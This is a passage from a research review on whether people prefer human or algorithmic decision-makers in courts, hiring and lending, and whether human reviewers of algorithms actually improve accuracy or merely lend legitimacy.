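An earlier and larger experiment found a much weaker preference. For *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed 9,030 American adults in 2022. Respondents compared ten pairs of decision-makers, who decided either whether to jail defendants before trial or whether to approve bank loans. For each decision-maker, they saw the rate of crime or loan default and the shares of low-risk white and minority people wrongly jailed or refused a loan. For about a third of respondents, every pair consisted of a human and an algorithm.

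Those respondents chose the judge over the algorithm by about 54 per cent to 46, and the bank manager by 52 to 48. They would have chosen the algorithm as often as the judge if its crime rate had been 8 percentage points lower. For loans, the published estimates imply that a default rate about one point lower would have been enough. A single figure for how much accuracy people will give up for a human is misleading, since the crime rates in the experiment ranged from 10 to 50 per cent and the default rates only from 0 to 10.

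The small average also hid a disagreement. Bansak and Paulson asked respondents which kind of decision-maker really does better in the world, both at keeping crime or defaults low and at treating racial groups equally:

| | Pretrial release | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Thought algorithms better at both | 33% | 38% |
| How often this group chose the algorithm | 56% | 54% |
| Thought humans better at both | 40% | 30% |
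| How often this group chose the human | 63% | 59% |

These beliefs should not have mattered, because respondents could see each decision-maker's results, and the results for humans and algorithms were drawn at random from the same ranges. Apparently many people did not fully believe the numbers, or they thought of strengths and weaknesses that the numbers left out. Either way, the finding supports the view that people want whichever decision-maker they expect to do better. However, respondents were asked about their beliefs after making the ten choices, so some may have picked the belief that justified their choices.

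It also suggests that stating an error rate can only partly control for respondents' beliefs about accuracy in any of these experiments. If respondents discount the stated figures, some of their apparent preference for a human for its own sake may still come from expecting fewer mistakes. The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' results.

### Choices with money at stake

In both experiments, people chose between imaginary systems. In *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), by contrast, participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would divide real money, and over 60 per cent chose the algorithm.

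The participants were mostly students in Hamburg. They earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them up and let each say whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. The human was a stranger who received a flat fee and was told to be fair. The algorithm imitated the choices of 506 people who had earlier said what division they thought was fair.

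Chugunova and Luhan expected fear of bias to make people more likely to choose the algorithm. In one version of the experiment, the human knew which of two paintings each participant preferred, a trivial preference that can still lead people to favour those who share it. Participants chose the algorithm 64 per cent of the time in that version and 63 per cent in the other. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. Among loan and rental applicants, by contrast, strong candidates leaned towards the algorithm.

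The description of the algorithm may explain part of its popularity. Participants knew that it drew on the views of several hundred people, so they were choosing between a crowd's judgement and one unknown person's. Chugunova and Luhan note that participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were avoiding the risk of an eccentric individual. But this doesn't show that they would have chosen an algorithm that worked differently.

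After seeing the results, the same people rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's on a seven-point scale, even allowing for how much each had gained or lost. Getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no difference to the ratings, so people may choose a machine and still like its decisions a little less. Ratings fell much further, by about 1.4 points, when a division followed no recognisable principle of fairness, whoever had made it. The algorithm produced such divisions more often than the humans did (13 per cent against 3 per cent).

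*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) studied punishment using real money. Four players received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a project that benefited everyone. Anyone who held points back was penalized, and could choose whether a computer or a human observer set the penalty. One version had two penalty scales, so someone who contributed half their points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked a scale at random, while the observer was free to choose.

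Players who had seriously broken the rule preferred the computer when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a person to be angry with them, though the choice alone can't confirm this. Players generally thought computer and human penalties were equally fair, except that they rated a human who chose the milder penalty higher than a computer that selected it by chance.

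The fine was the same in both cases, so neither accuracy nor money explains the difference. Players seem to have valued that somebody could have been harsh and chose not to be. This is some of the most direct evidence that people want something from a human besides better results. It isn't conclusive, because players rated only the kind of punisher they had picked, and those who picked the human may have been more inclined to rate a human favorably.

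### Whether good results excuse a suspect process

The evidence so far concerns how often a system is right. Martin and Waldman instead varied whether a company's automated decision turned out well for the person affected. This differs slightly from accuracy, because correctly rejecting an applicant is still a bad outcome for that applicant.

On a scale from −100 to +100, decisions with good outcomes averaged 33 for legitimacy and those with bad outcomes −4. The right to appeal to a review board raised the rating after a bad outcome to 18, which narrowed the gap, but made no real difference after a good one. This is compatible with the steady value of appeals among job seekers. Only people who lose need an appeal, and the job seekers did not yet know whether they would lose.

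When respondents read that the program had partly relied on race, the rating for good outcomes fell from 33 to −34, well below the rating for bad outcomes that did not involve race. Adding an appeal raised it only to −25. Hiring a professional to oversee the program did not help legitimacy either. At best, it did about as well as notifying people that a program had made the decision, and in one version it did 6 points worse. People evidently value a human overseer much less than they value the human decision-maker in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

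*Artificial fairness?* reports an experiment on police decisions that varied the outcome and whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. A successful outcome raised trust more than having a human decide. For decisions about an individual, people trusted a successful algorithm almost as much as a successful human, but for decisions about an area, they trusted it no more than a human who had failed.

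People also say they want to understand how a machine decides, but how much they want this depends on whether they have to give anything up for it. In one of the studies in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, by Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), 261 Americans rated how important it was that an AI be explainable, for AIs that were right between 60 and 90 per cent of the time. The average rating was at least 3.7 out of 5 at every level of accuracy and fell only slightly as accuracy rose, much as the job seekers continued to value explanations.

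In two further studies, people used a slider to trade off an AI's accuracy against its explainability. The slider ran from completely accurate but impossible to explain to completely explainable but not accurate at all. On average people leaned towards accuracy, and they did so more when the stakes were high, which is also when people in the earlier studies had called explanations most important. The slider probably exaggerates the preference for accuracy, because an AI that is never accurate is useless however well it can be explained.

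*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports a more mixed answer from two British citizens' juries of 18 people, who discussed the question for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in health care, but in other areas they valued explanations at least as much, partly because an explanation helps people improve their chances next time.

Similarly, Bansak and Paulson's respondents gave racial fairness less weight when they had to trade it off against accuracy. Asked directly about pretrial release, 26 per cent said that equal error rates for white and minority defendants mattered most, a larger share than chose a low rate of wrongful detention. But when they chose between decision-makers, they valued closing a 20-point racial gap in error rates no more than cutting both groups' error rates by 3 points. Polls about one good thing at a time will therefore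 overstate how much people would sacrifice for it, and this probably applies to polls about wanting a human too.

### Who is asked, and what they are comparing

The gap between the two large American experiments is bigger than it appears from the published effects. Job seekers chose a system in which the AI decided alone 32 per cent of the times it was offered. About a third of those times, the alternative was also an AI deciding alone, so each was necessarily chosen half the time on average. For the overall figure to be 32 per cent, job seekers must have chosen the AI alone only about 23 per cent of the time when the alternative included a human. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, respondents chose algorithms over judges 46 per cent of the time.

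The job seekers were choosing how an employer would judge them, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents were observers. People may well care more about who decides when they are the ones being judged, but that can't fully explain the difference. The students in Hamburg were also choosing who would judge them, with their own money at stake, and most chose the algorithm.

The options respondents chose between probably matter at least as much. Every human in the hiring experiment worked with an AI, so respondents could choose a human without giving up the AI. Bansak and Paulson made people choose one or the other, as did Chugunova and Luhan. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents also preferred a combination of the two. Some of the 27 points for human involvement may therefore come from people liking the combination. An experiment that also offered a human working without AI could measure how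 much.

For an employer, this means better accuracy may be enough to win people over when software replaces an unaided human, but not when the alternative is the same software with a human in charge. Wang and colleagues also measured perceived legitimacy directly, by asking whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide that way. The average answer was 2.85 out of 5, below the 3.24 for willingness to apply. About 8 per cent of respondents doubted the employer's right but intended to apply anyway, so the number of applications won't show an employer whether people accept how it decides.

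## What changes when a human signs off on a machine's decision

The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study wanted a human in charge of the hiring software, but the material they read didn't specify how much work that human would do. A recruiter who receives an AI's suggestions might reread every application, or might accept three hundred suggestions in a morning. An employer or court that has to pay for the human's time will want to know whether the people affected care how thorough the review is.

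In courts, people seem to care very little how thoroughly a judge reviews the machine's decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Three of the five researchers had run the robot-court experiments of 2022, which compared a human only with an algorithm, and the new experiments added a hybrid procedure in which a judge had the final say. In a talk of the same title, Hermstrüwer (2026) explained that the judge's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others. Participants again thought the algorithm less fair than the human, but the hybrid procedure eliminated the gap, even when the review was brief.

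The robot-court experiments found a gap in perceived fairness of about half a point on a seven-point scale. If the gap was similar this time, a quick look by a judge raised perceived fairness about as much as a hearing and an interpretable decision combined had in those experiments.

Smaller studies had similar results. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, showed 264 people a legal decision and varied only whether it came from a human, an AI or both. People rated the AI's decision as less fair, both in procedure and in how it treated the parties, but viewed the hybrid decision much like the human one. Each version had perhaps 90 readers, so the study could have missed a difference of several tenths of a point. In an earlier study of 600 people, the legal scholar Ric Simmons found that bail decisions seemed equally fair whether or not a "computer program" assisted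 the judge.

The hybrid procedure closed the whole gap among White participants and among conservatives, but only part of it among Black liberals. Earlier accounts of the project described the racial difference differently. ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, announced a talk based on about the first 4,800 observations, in which the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. In March 2026, with more than 7,400 observations, Hermstrüwer emphasised that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did. These statements are compatible, but a result that appears only after dividing the sample by both race and politics is less secure than the main one.

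A reviewing judge reassures mainly people who expect judges to correct injustice. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite evidence that people making bail decisions with an algorithm's help were more likely to depart from its recommendation to the disadvantage of Black defendants. This gives some grounds for doubting that adding a judge makes a program fairer, although the new experiments don't establish that Black liberals had this doubt in mind.

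### How much the human has to do

The earlier experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach gives a less tidy answer, because there the amount of human work did matter. Each respondent read about one of four arrangements, applied to the police, school and refugee cases. The table shows average fairness out of 7:

| | Human alone | Human with machine, always does own analysis | Human with machine, sometimes does own analysis | Machine alone |
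|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugees | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

On average, people rated the human who always did a separate analysis fairest, above even the human who worked without a machine. The human who usually followed the machine and only sometimes did a separate analysis scored 0.20 points above the machine and about the same as the human working alone. This last result agrees with the court experiments.

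But the agreement depends on averaging the cases. For school admissions, the board that usually followed the program scored 0.29 points below the board that worked without one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the police case, respondents rated an officer deciding alone no higher than the machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd, had damaged trust in officers. The low score for officers reduces the average for humans deciding alone, which makes occasional review look better by comparison. The advantage of occasional review over the machine was also too small to detect in the police case or the refugee case taken separately.

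It is unclear why thoroughness should matter for a school board but not for a judge. It may be important that, in the descriptions, a judge who reviews briefly still looks at every case, whereas the school board leaves most applications to the program. People may mind a quick look less than no look at all. They may also trust judges more than other officials to notice problems in a file.

Another possibility is that people can't easily tell whether a judge's brief review is enough when they have no thorough review to compare it with. Similarly, Bigman and Gray found that HealthComp's better success rate persuaded people only when they could see the doctor's rate beside it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an experiment by Nagtegaal, people preferred hybrid decisions on complex tasks when they compared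 the options side by side, but not when separate groups each judged one. If thoroughness works the same way, defendants who see only one kind of court might accept a brief review, while voters choosing between two court reforms might insist on the thorough one.

### What the human adds, in respondents' eyes

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked people how accurate they expected each arrangement's predictions to be. The human who always did a separate analysis scored 5.20 out of 7, the human who sometimes did one 5.01, the human alone 4.90 and the machine alone 4.83. Their mediation analysis suggests that people liked adding a machine to a careful human largely because they expected better predictions. Expected accuracy does not explain why people considered the machine alone less fair than the human alone, since they thought the two were about equally accurate.

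This doesn't match the robot-court experiments, where expected accuracy explained more of the human judge's advantage than any other belief did. Both findings rest on mediation analysis, so neither is conclusive. The two projects also asked about different tasks, and predicting whether a pupil will graduate is narrower than deciding a case correctly.

Some of the appeal of having a human occasionally review a program's decisions seems to rest on a belief that the two together get more cases right, which could be mistaken. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data, people who expected this arrangement to be as accurate as a human deciding alone tended to rate it slightly lower, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

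### Deciding with advice, or supervising

Some experiments have found no benefit from human supervision. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied loan applications decided by an AI, with a human supervising the cases in which the AI had low confidence. The supervisor made no detectable difference to perceived fairness. An earlier experiment by another team found the same when a human supervised every decision.

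Two years later, some of the same researchers got a very different result. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 others a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday lets. In the automated version, the AI evaluated a reported address and its output triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the hybrid version, the AI only flagged the address, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the hybrid version about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, a far larger effect than any in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study.

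The researchers also varied whether the AI followed rules or calculated probabilities, and whether it used public records or camera footage. Neither choice by itself had a clear effect on how honest and principled people thought the decision-maker was, although most of the interviewees had said they wanted to know which rule they had broken. Having a civil servant decide made the city seem more capable, more honest and more benevolent. The average benevolence rating was still negative, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with −1.68 when the AI decided alone.

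Yurrita and colleagues report that perceived ability accounted for the entire effect on fairness, and that perceived integrity also did in a separate analysis. The two can't each independently explain the whole effect. The two sets of answers probably overlap heavily, because people who liked the arrangement rated it highly on everything.

The researchers think that the results differ from those of 2023 partly because of the human's role. They distinguish advisory control, in which the machine informs a human who decides, from supervisory control, in which the machine decides and a human oversees it. This distinction fits several other findings. The judges in the 2026 court experiments decided with a machine's advice, and people found them fair. In Martin and Waldman's study, having a company hire a professional to oversee a program didn't make the program seem more legitimate, and giving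 a human the power to override a computer made no difference to Kramer and colleagues' respondents. Gallup's patients may be an exception, since many accepted AI decisions that a clinician could override, but Gallup didn't ask a comparison group about AI without a clinician.

These studies differ in too many other ways to prove the point. Small samples could also have hidden a small benefit of supervision, since the occasional reviewer's advantage over the machine was only 0.20 points with about 400 people in each group. A better test would hold the human's work constant, say at thirty seconds per file. Some respondents would read that the judge decides after seeing the program's recommendation, and others that the program decides and the judge checks its decision. If respondents found the first description fairer, they would be responding more to the human's title than to the human's work.

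### Why a little control may be enough

The best-known evidence that small amounts of control satisfy people is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, the researchers who named algorithm aversion. They asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model that they knew to be imperfect. In the first study, only about a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. A further study tightened the limit to five points and then to two with little effect, so people wanted some control over the result but did not seem to mind how much.

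That resembles the finding about brief review, except that the forecasters could adjust the model themselves, while a defendant can only hope that the judge will. The forecasting result therefore explains more directly why a judge might agree to work with a program than why a defendant would accept the outcome.

A defendant may want a human to sign off because that person could make an exception. John, the bail applicant in the robot-court experiments, was his family's only earner, and a judge with the power to depart from the recommendation might act on that. The judge must have this power for the hope to make sense, but need not use it often, which would explain why people cared so little about how thorough the review was. Locci and Massoni's players seemed to value something similar in a lenient human punisher. Kramer and colleagues' findings count against this explanation, because a supervisor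 who can override a computer can also make exceptions, yet their respondents gave that power no weight.

Respondents may also assume more about a brief review than they are told. They could take "brief" to mean that the judge is experienced and knows what to look for, in which case their approval would not show that they accept a careless judge.

### Approval beforehand and appeal afterwards

A human can instead review the machine's decision after somebody objects. In the surveys described earlier, job seekers valued a human decision-maker more than an appeal, while Martin and Waldman's respondents valued an appeal more than a human overseer. This apparent conflict mostly disappears if people care about the human's role, because the job seekers' human made the decision, while the overseer only supervised it.

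Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, used a conjoint experiment to compare ways of appealing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review, and a quick result. Participants said such a review would be more likely to go their way and to take proper account of their situation, and some mentioned dignity. Human approval beforehand does little to satisfy the wish to take part, since a judge can approve a recommendation without hearing from the defendant.

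The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The AI analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues. The parties can also check the AI's summary of their claims before the case proceeds, which gives them some say that sign-off alone would not. Judging by Chen and colleagues' results for arbitration, the public would probably find this as fair as conventional arbitration even if the arbitrator read the draft quickly. The association would therefore face little public pressure to require careful reading, though the parties' lawyers might press for it.

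In the online service for civil money claims in England, software can decide one narrow question before a judge gets involved. When a defendant admits owing money but the two sides can't agree how to repay it, the software can work out a repayment plan from the defendant's finances. A party who is unhappy with the plan can then ask a judge to decide. Most plans don't need to go to a judge, so the service saves far more judicial time than requiring a judge to approve each one.

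A bad arbitration award goes out if the arbitrator doesn't pay attention, while a bad repayment plan stands if the debtor doesn't complain. Debtors may not have time to complain, may not know the plan is wrong, or may be afraid of making matters worse. But the judge who hears a debtor's complaint hasn't already approved the plan, whereas an arbitrator who has signed an award has endorsed the machine's reasoning and would have to admit a mistake to change it.

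### Human-washing

If people find a brief review as fair as a thorough one, an institution can appoint a nominal reviewer who seldom changes anything and get the same public approval for less money. Chen and colleagues warn that their result raises the risk of such human-washing, because token oversight may make people accept a flawed process. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, overseers followed a discriminatory AI's advice as readily as a fair one's.

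In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between a human having authority over a decision and only appearing to have it. They call the appearance without the authority "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a feature that a new object keeps from an older one for appearance's sake, like the shutter sound on a phone's camera. They argue that the mismatch between apparent and real authority keeps individuals from making informed choices about automated systems and makes it harder for the public to govern them.

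In the court experiments, participants accepted the procedure even when they were told that the judge's review was brief. Telling people the truth about nominal reviewers might therefore do less to stop human-washing than *Strange Loops* suggests. Participants' reasons also matter, because if they approved on the assumption that a judge will probably catch the worst errors, evidence about how reviewers behave could refute it. If they simply think that a judge ought to put their name to a prison sentence, they have not made a factual mistake.

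Defenders of sign-off can reply that even a nominal reviewer gives people ways to challenge decisions and correct errors that they would not have if the machine's decision were final. A defendant's lawyer can write to a named judge who has the power to change the decision and point out that the program did not account for a dependent child. A journalist or a superior can ask the same judge to explain a strange result. If someone finds an error, the court can give its reviewers more time without having to create the post or change who holds authority.

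The reply is strongest where the people affected know who the reviewer is, can reach that person, and receive reasons specific enough to dispute. Henning and Langenbach found that individual reasons also narrow the fairness gap when there is no human reviewer. Where those conditions are missing, people can seldom use the route in practice. A recruiter who clears three hundred applications in a morning has the power to change each result, but a rejected applicant who never learns the recruiter's name can't ask the recruiter to use it. The employer could publish how often its reviewers overrule the software, although a rate near zero could mean either that the program is excellent or that the reviewers aren't checking its recommendations. To tell the two apart, an auditor could add some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers stop.

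## Whether the retained human makes decisions more accurate

An auditor who tests reviewers with planted errors also needs to count the correct recommendations that the reviewers reverse. If a court's reviewers correct ten of its program's mistakes but reverse thirty correct recommendations, the court's decisions become less accurate.

A retained human can correct the machine's errors, take the blame for them, and make the decision acceptable to the people it affects. One person can do all three, but evidence that they do one well doesn't show that they do the others well. To test whether reviewers correct errors, researchers have to compare the final decisions with what the machine would have decided alone, in cases where they can find out the right answer. To test whether reviewers absorb blame, they have to compare who gets punished after a failure with who could have prevented it. Acceptability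 is the easiest to test, since people need only rate the same decision with and without the human. Even a brief review by a judge was enough to make an algorithm's decisions seem as fair as a human's.

### The arithmetic of overrides

In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong answer removes an error and reversing a right answer creates one. Suppose a reviewer makes N overrides, and a share p of them hit the machine's errors. The review removes Np errors and adds N(1 − p), so the total changes by

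N(1 − p) − Np = N(1 − 2p)

Review therefore reduces errors only if p is more than one half.

In a hypothetical case, a program decides 1,000 applications for a benefit and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 80 of the decisions, 25 of which were wrong. That leaves 75 of the program's errors and adds 55 new ones, for a total of 130. Overriding 80 decisions at random would have corrected only about 8 errors, so the reviewer corrects about three times as many as chance would and still makes the agency less accurate.

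The reviewer catches a quarter of the program's errors and reverses about 6 per cent of its correct decisions. If those habits stay the same, the effect of the review depends on how good the program is:

| Program's errors in 1,000 | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 60 | 75 |
| 100 | 25 | 55 | 130 |
| 200 | 50 | 49 | 199 |
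| 400 | 100 | 37 | 337 |

A reviewer whose overrides make a poor program more accurate can make a good one less accurate, so as programs improve, reviewers have to override more selectively just to avoid lowering accuracy. A nominal reviewer almost never overrides the program, whether from trust, haste or inattention, and so has little effect on accuracy.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the agency thinks a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, and the reviewer corrected 25 wrongful refusals but added 55 wrongful grants, the review did more good than harm (25 × 3 = 75, against 55). Decisions with many possible answers, such as diagnoses, also need a different count, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

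### Reviewers who intervene in the wrong places

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured acceptance and accuracy in the same experiment. They paid 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. Participants chose between a statistical model's recommendations and another person's, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

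Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not adjust its recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Being able to adjust it also made them more confident in their predictions. But those predictions were slightly less accurate, missing the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 when participants could not adjust the recommendation.

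Participants changed 63 per cent of the model's recommendations, but they had trouble telling which ones needed changing. They adjusted 60 per cent of the worst recommendations, those at least 26 points off, and 64 per cent of the rest. When they did adjust one of the worst, they moved it less (9.6 points against 11.3). This is probably because they saw the same nine facts as the model. If a pupil's background suggested the wrong score, it would mislead them too, and they would see nothing on the screen to make them suspect an error.

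The loss of accuracy was small, and trained admissions officers with a fuller file might have avoided it. The extra acceptance also came from the people using the model, not from pupils whose future depended on it. Even so, these fairly technology-friendly participants wanted a human to monitor algorithms in important decisions. Their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

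Even experienced professionals made poor use of an AI's recommendations in an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Human resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of applicants who had already done a paid task, so the researchers knew how each applicant had performed. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendations than by deciding for themselves. They went against them so often that participants with an AI earned no more than those without one.

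They were also poor at stopping discrimination. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. Those who used a version of the AI that favoured men and Germans discriminated against women and Italians, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A version that did not use gender or nationality removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. So the overseers ignored the AI often enough to lose money, but not when doing so would have prevented discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests that their instructions were part of the problem.

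### Better than the human, worse than the machine

Many studies report that people do better with AI than without it, which helps a hospital decide whether to give its doctors a program. To decide whether to keep a doctor in charge of the program, the hospital also needs to know how the program does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

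The average conceals two opposite results. Where humans were better than the AI, combining them beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a human lowered performance by 0.54. One team whose work Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
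| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Over 1,000 hotel reviews, involving a human would increase the number of errors from 270 to 310. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, the people who can safely override the machine are those who would do nearly as well without it, and there will be fewer of them as the machine improves.

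The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. The results were similar, with human-AI combinations outperforming humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations but falling 0.35 short of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

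The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of these studies tested the AI alone. Comparing the combination with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, is also slightly unfair to the combination, since the better result is partly due to luck. Published experiments also tested older models than those now in use, so the figures may understate how often the AI outperforms the human today.

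### Judges and risk scores

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review how judges use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. They conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. In the first randomised trial in a working court, judges who saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but they made about as many mistakes about reoffending as judges who did not see it.

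That trial tested whether the score helps the judge. A separate question is whether the judge improves on the score, and the answer depends on which score is used. In a further analysis of the Public Safety Assessment, the score alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Most scores in use are simple formulas whose predictions are far from perfect. In a simulation using past bail cases, a stronger machine-learning system could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, compared with the judges' decisions.

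Counting a judge's errors is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated these missing outcomes in a large American city where cases reach bail judges more or less at random. They used the behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges released but strict judges would have jailed. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that they would not mistake leniency for skill.

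Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so that group was about six people.

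This is the best available evidence that human discretion makes real decisions less accurate, because it comes from professional judges handling cases that mattered. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of over-reliance in courts, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentencing weakened over time. Neither finding supports the common worry that judges simply follow the machine's output.

### Diagnosis with current models

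On some tasks, AI is now much more accurate than doctors working without it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

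The hard cases favor the AI somewhat. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) notes that specialists or teams usually handle such patients, and that the study compared the system only with generalists. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes other experiments in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from a real emergency department.

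Microsoft's study compared AI with doctors but did not test doctors reviewing the AI's diagnoses. Its results can still give a rough idea of what a reviewer would face. The AI was right in 83 per cent of the hard cases and generalists in 36 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, then in 100 such cases there would be about 6 where the doctor was right and the AI wrong, and about 53 where the AI was right and the doctor wrong. A reviewer who insisted on their own diagnosis in every disagreement would lower accuracy from 83 to 36 per cent, while one who overrode the AI only in the 6 cases would raise it to 89 per cent. The real number is likely to be smaller than 6, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder for doctors too.

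Simulated cases also remove one of the doctor's advantages, the ability to notice things at the bedside that nobody has written down. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. How much it helps answer this question will depend on whether it records what the AI would have done alone, as well as what the doctors did when using it.

### When a human does add accuracy

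A human reviewer most clearly improves accuracy when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. The successful judges in Angelova and colleagues' study used the defendants' recorded details in much the same way as the others, so their advantage seems to have come from information outside the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges had access to the same kind of extra information but used it badly. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

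Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found more encouraging results at a child-protection hotline, where call workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's students, the hotline workers could draw on what the caller had told them, which may have helped them notice some of the errors.

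A faulty machine can still mislead some people who have fresh information. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with support from a supposed AI, and incorrect support distorted their judgements. An agency could ask its reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's output, which would also give the agency the data to work out p.

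Rare cases are harder to assess. A program trained on thousands of ordinary applicants may fail on one with an unusual history, and a human reviewer may notice the problem. But the reviewer also has to leave the program's decisions about ordinary applicants unchanged. If 10 applications in 1,000 are exceptional and the reviewer treats 50 as exceptional, including all 10, then p is 0.2. Assuming the program was right about the other 40, the review corrects 10 errors and adds 40. People tend to overestimate how unusual they are, and a conscientious reviewer who looks for what is special in every file could overestimate how unusual the applicants are too.

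A human reviewer is more useful when conditions change. A new law, a new disease or a fault in the data can make the cases a program learned from a poor guide to new ones. The program then makes many more errors, and a reviewer who used to make decisions less accurate can start to improve them. In the invented benefits office, the reviewer starts to help once the program gets about 200 decisions in 1,000 wrong. The most useful response may then be to notice the problem and switch the program off, which requires somebody to look across many cases instead of approving them one at a time.

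### Taking the blame

A human who seldom improves the decision can still be useful to the institution, because somebody has to answer for failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

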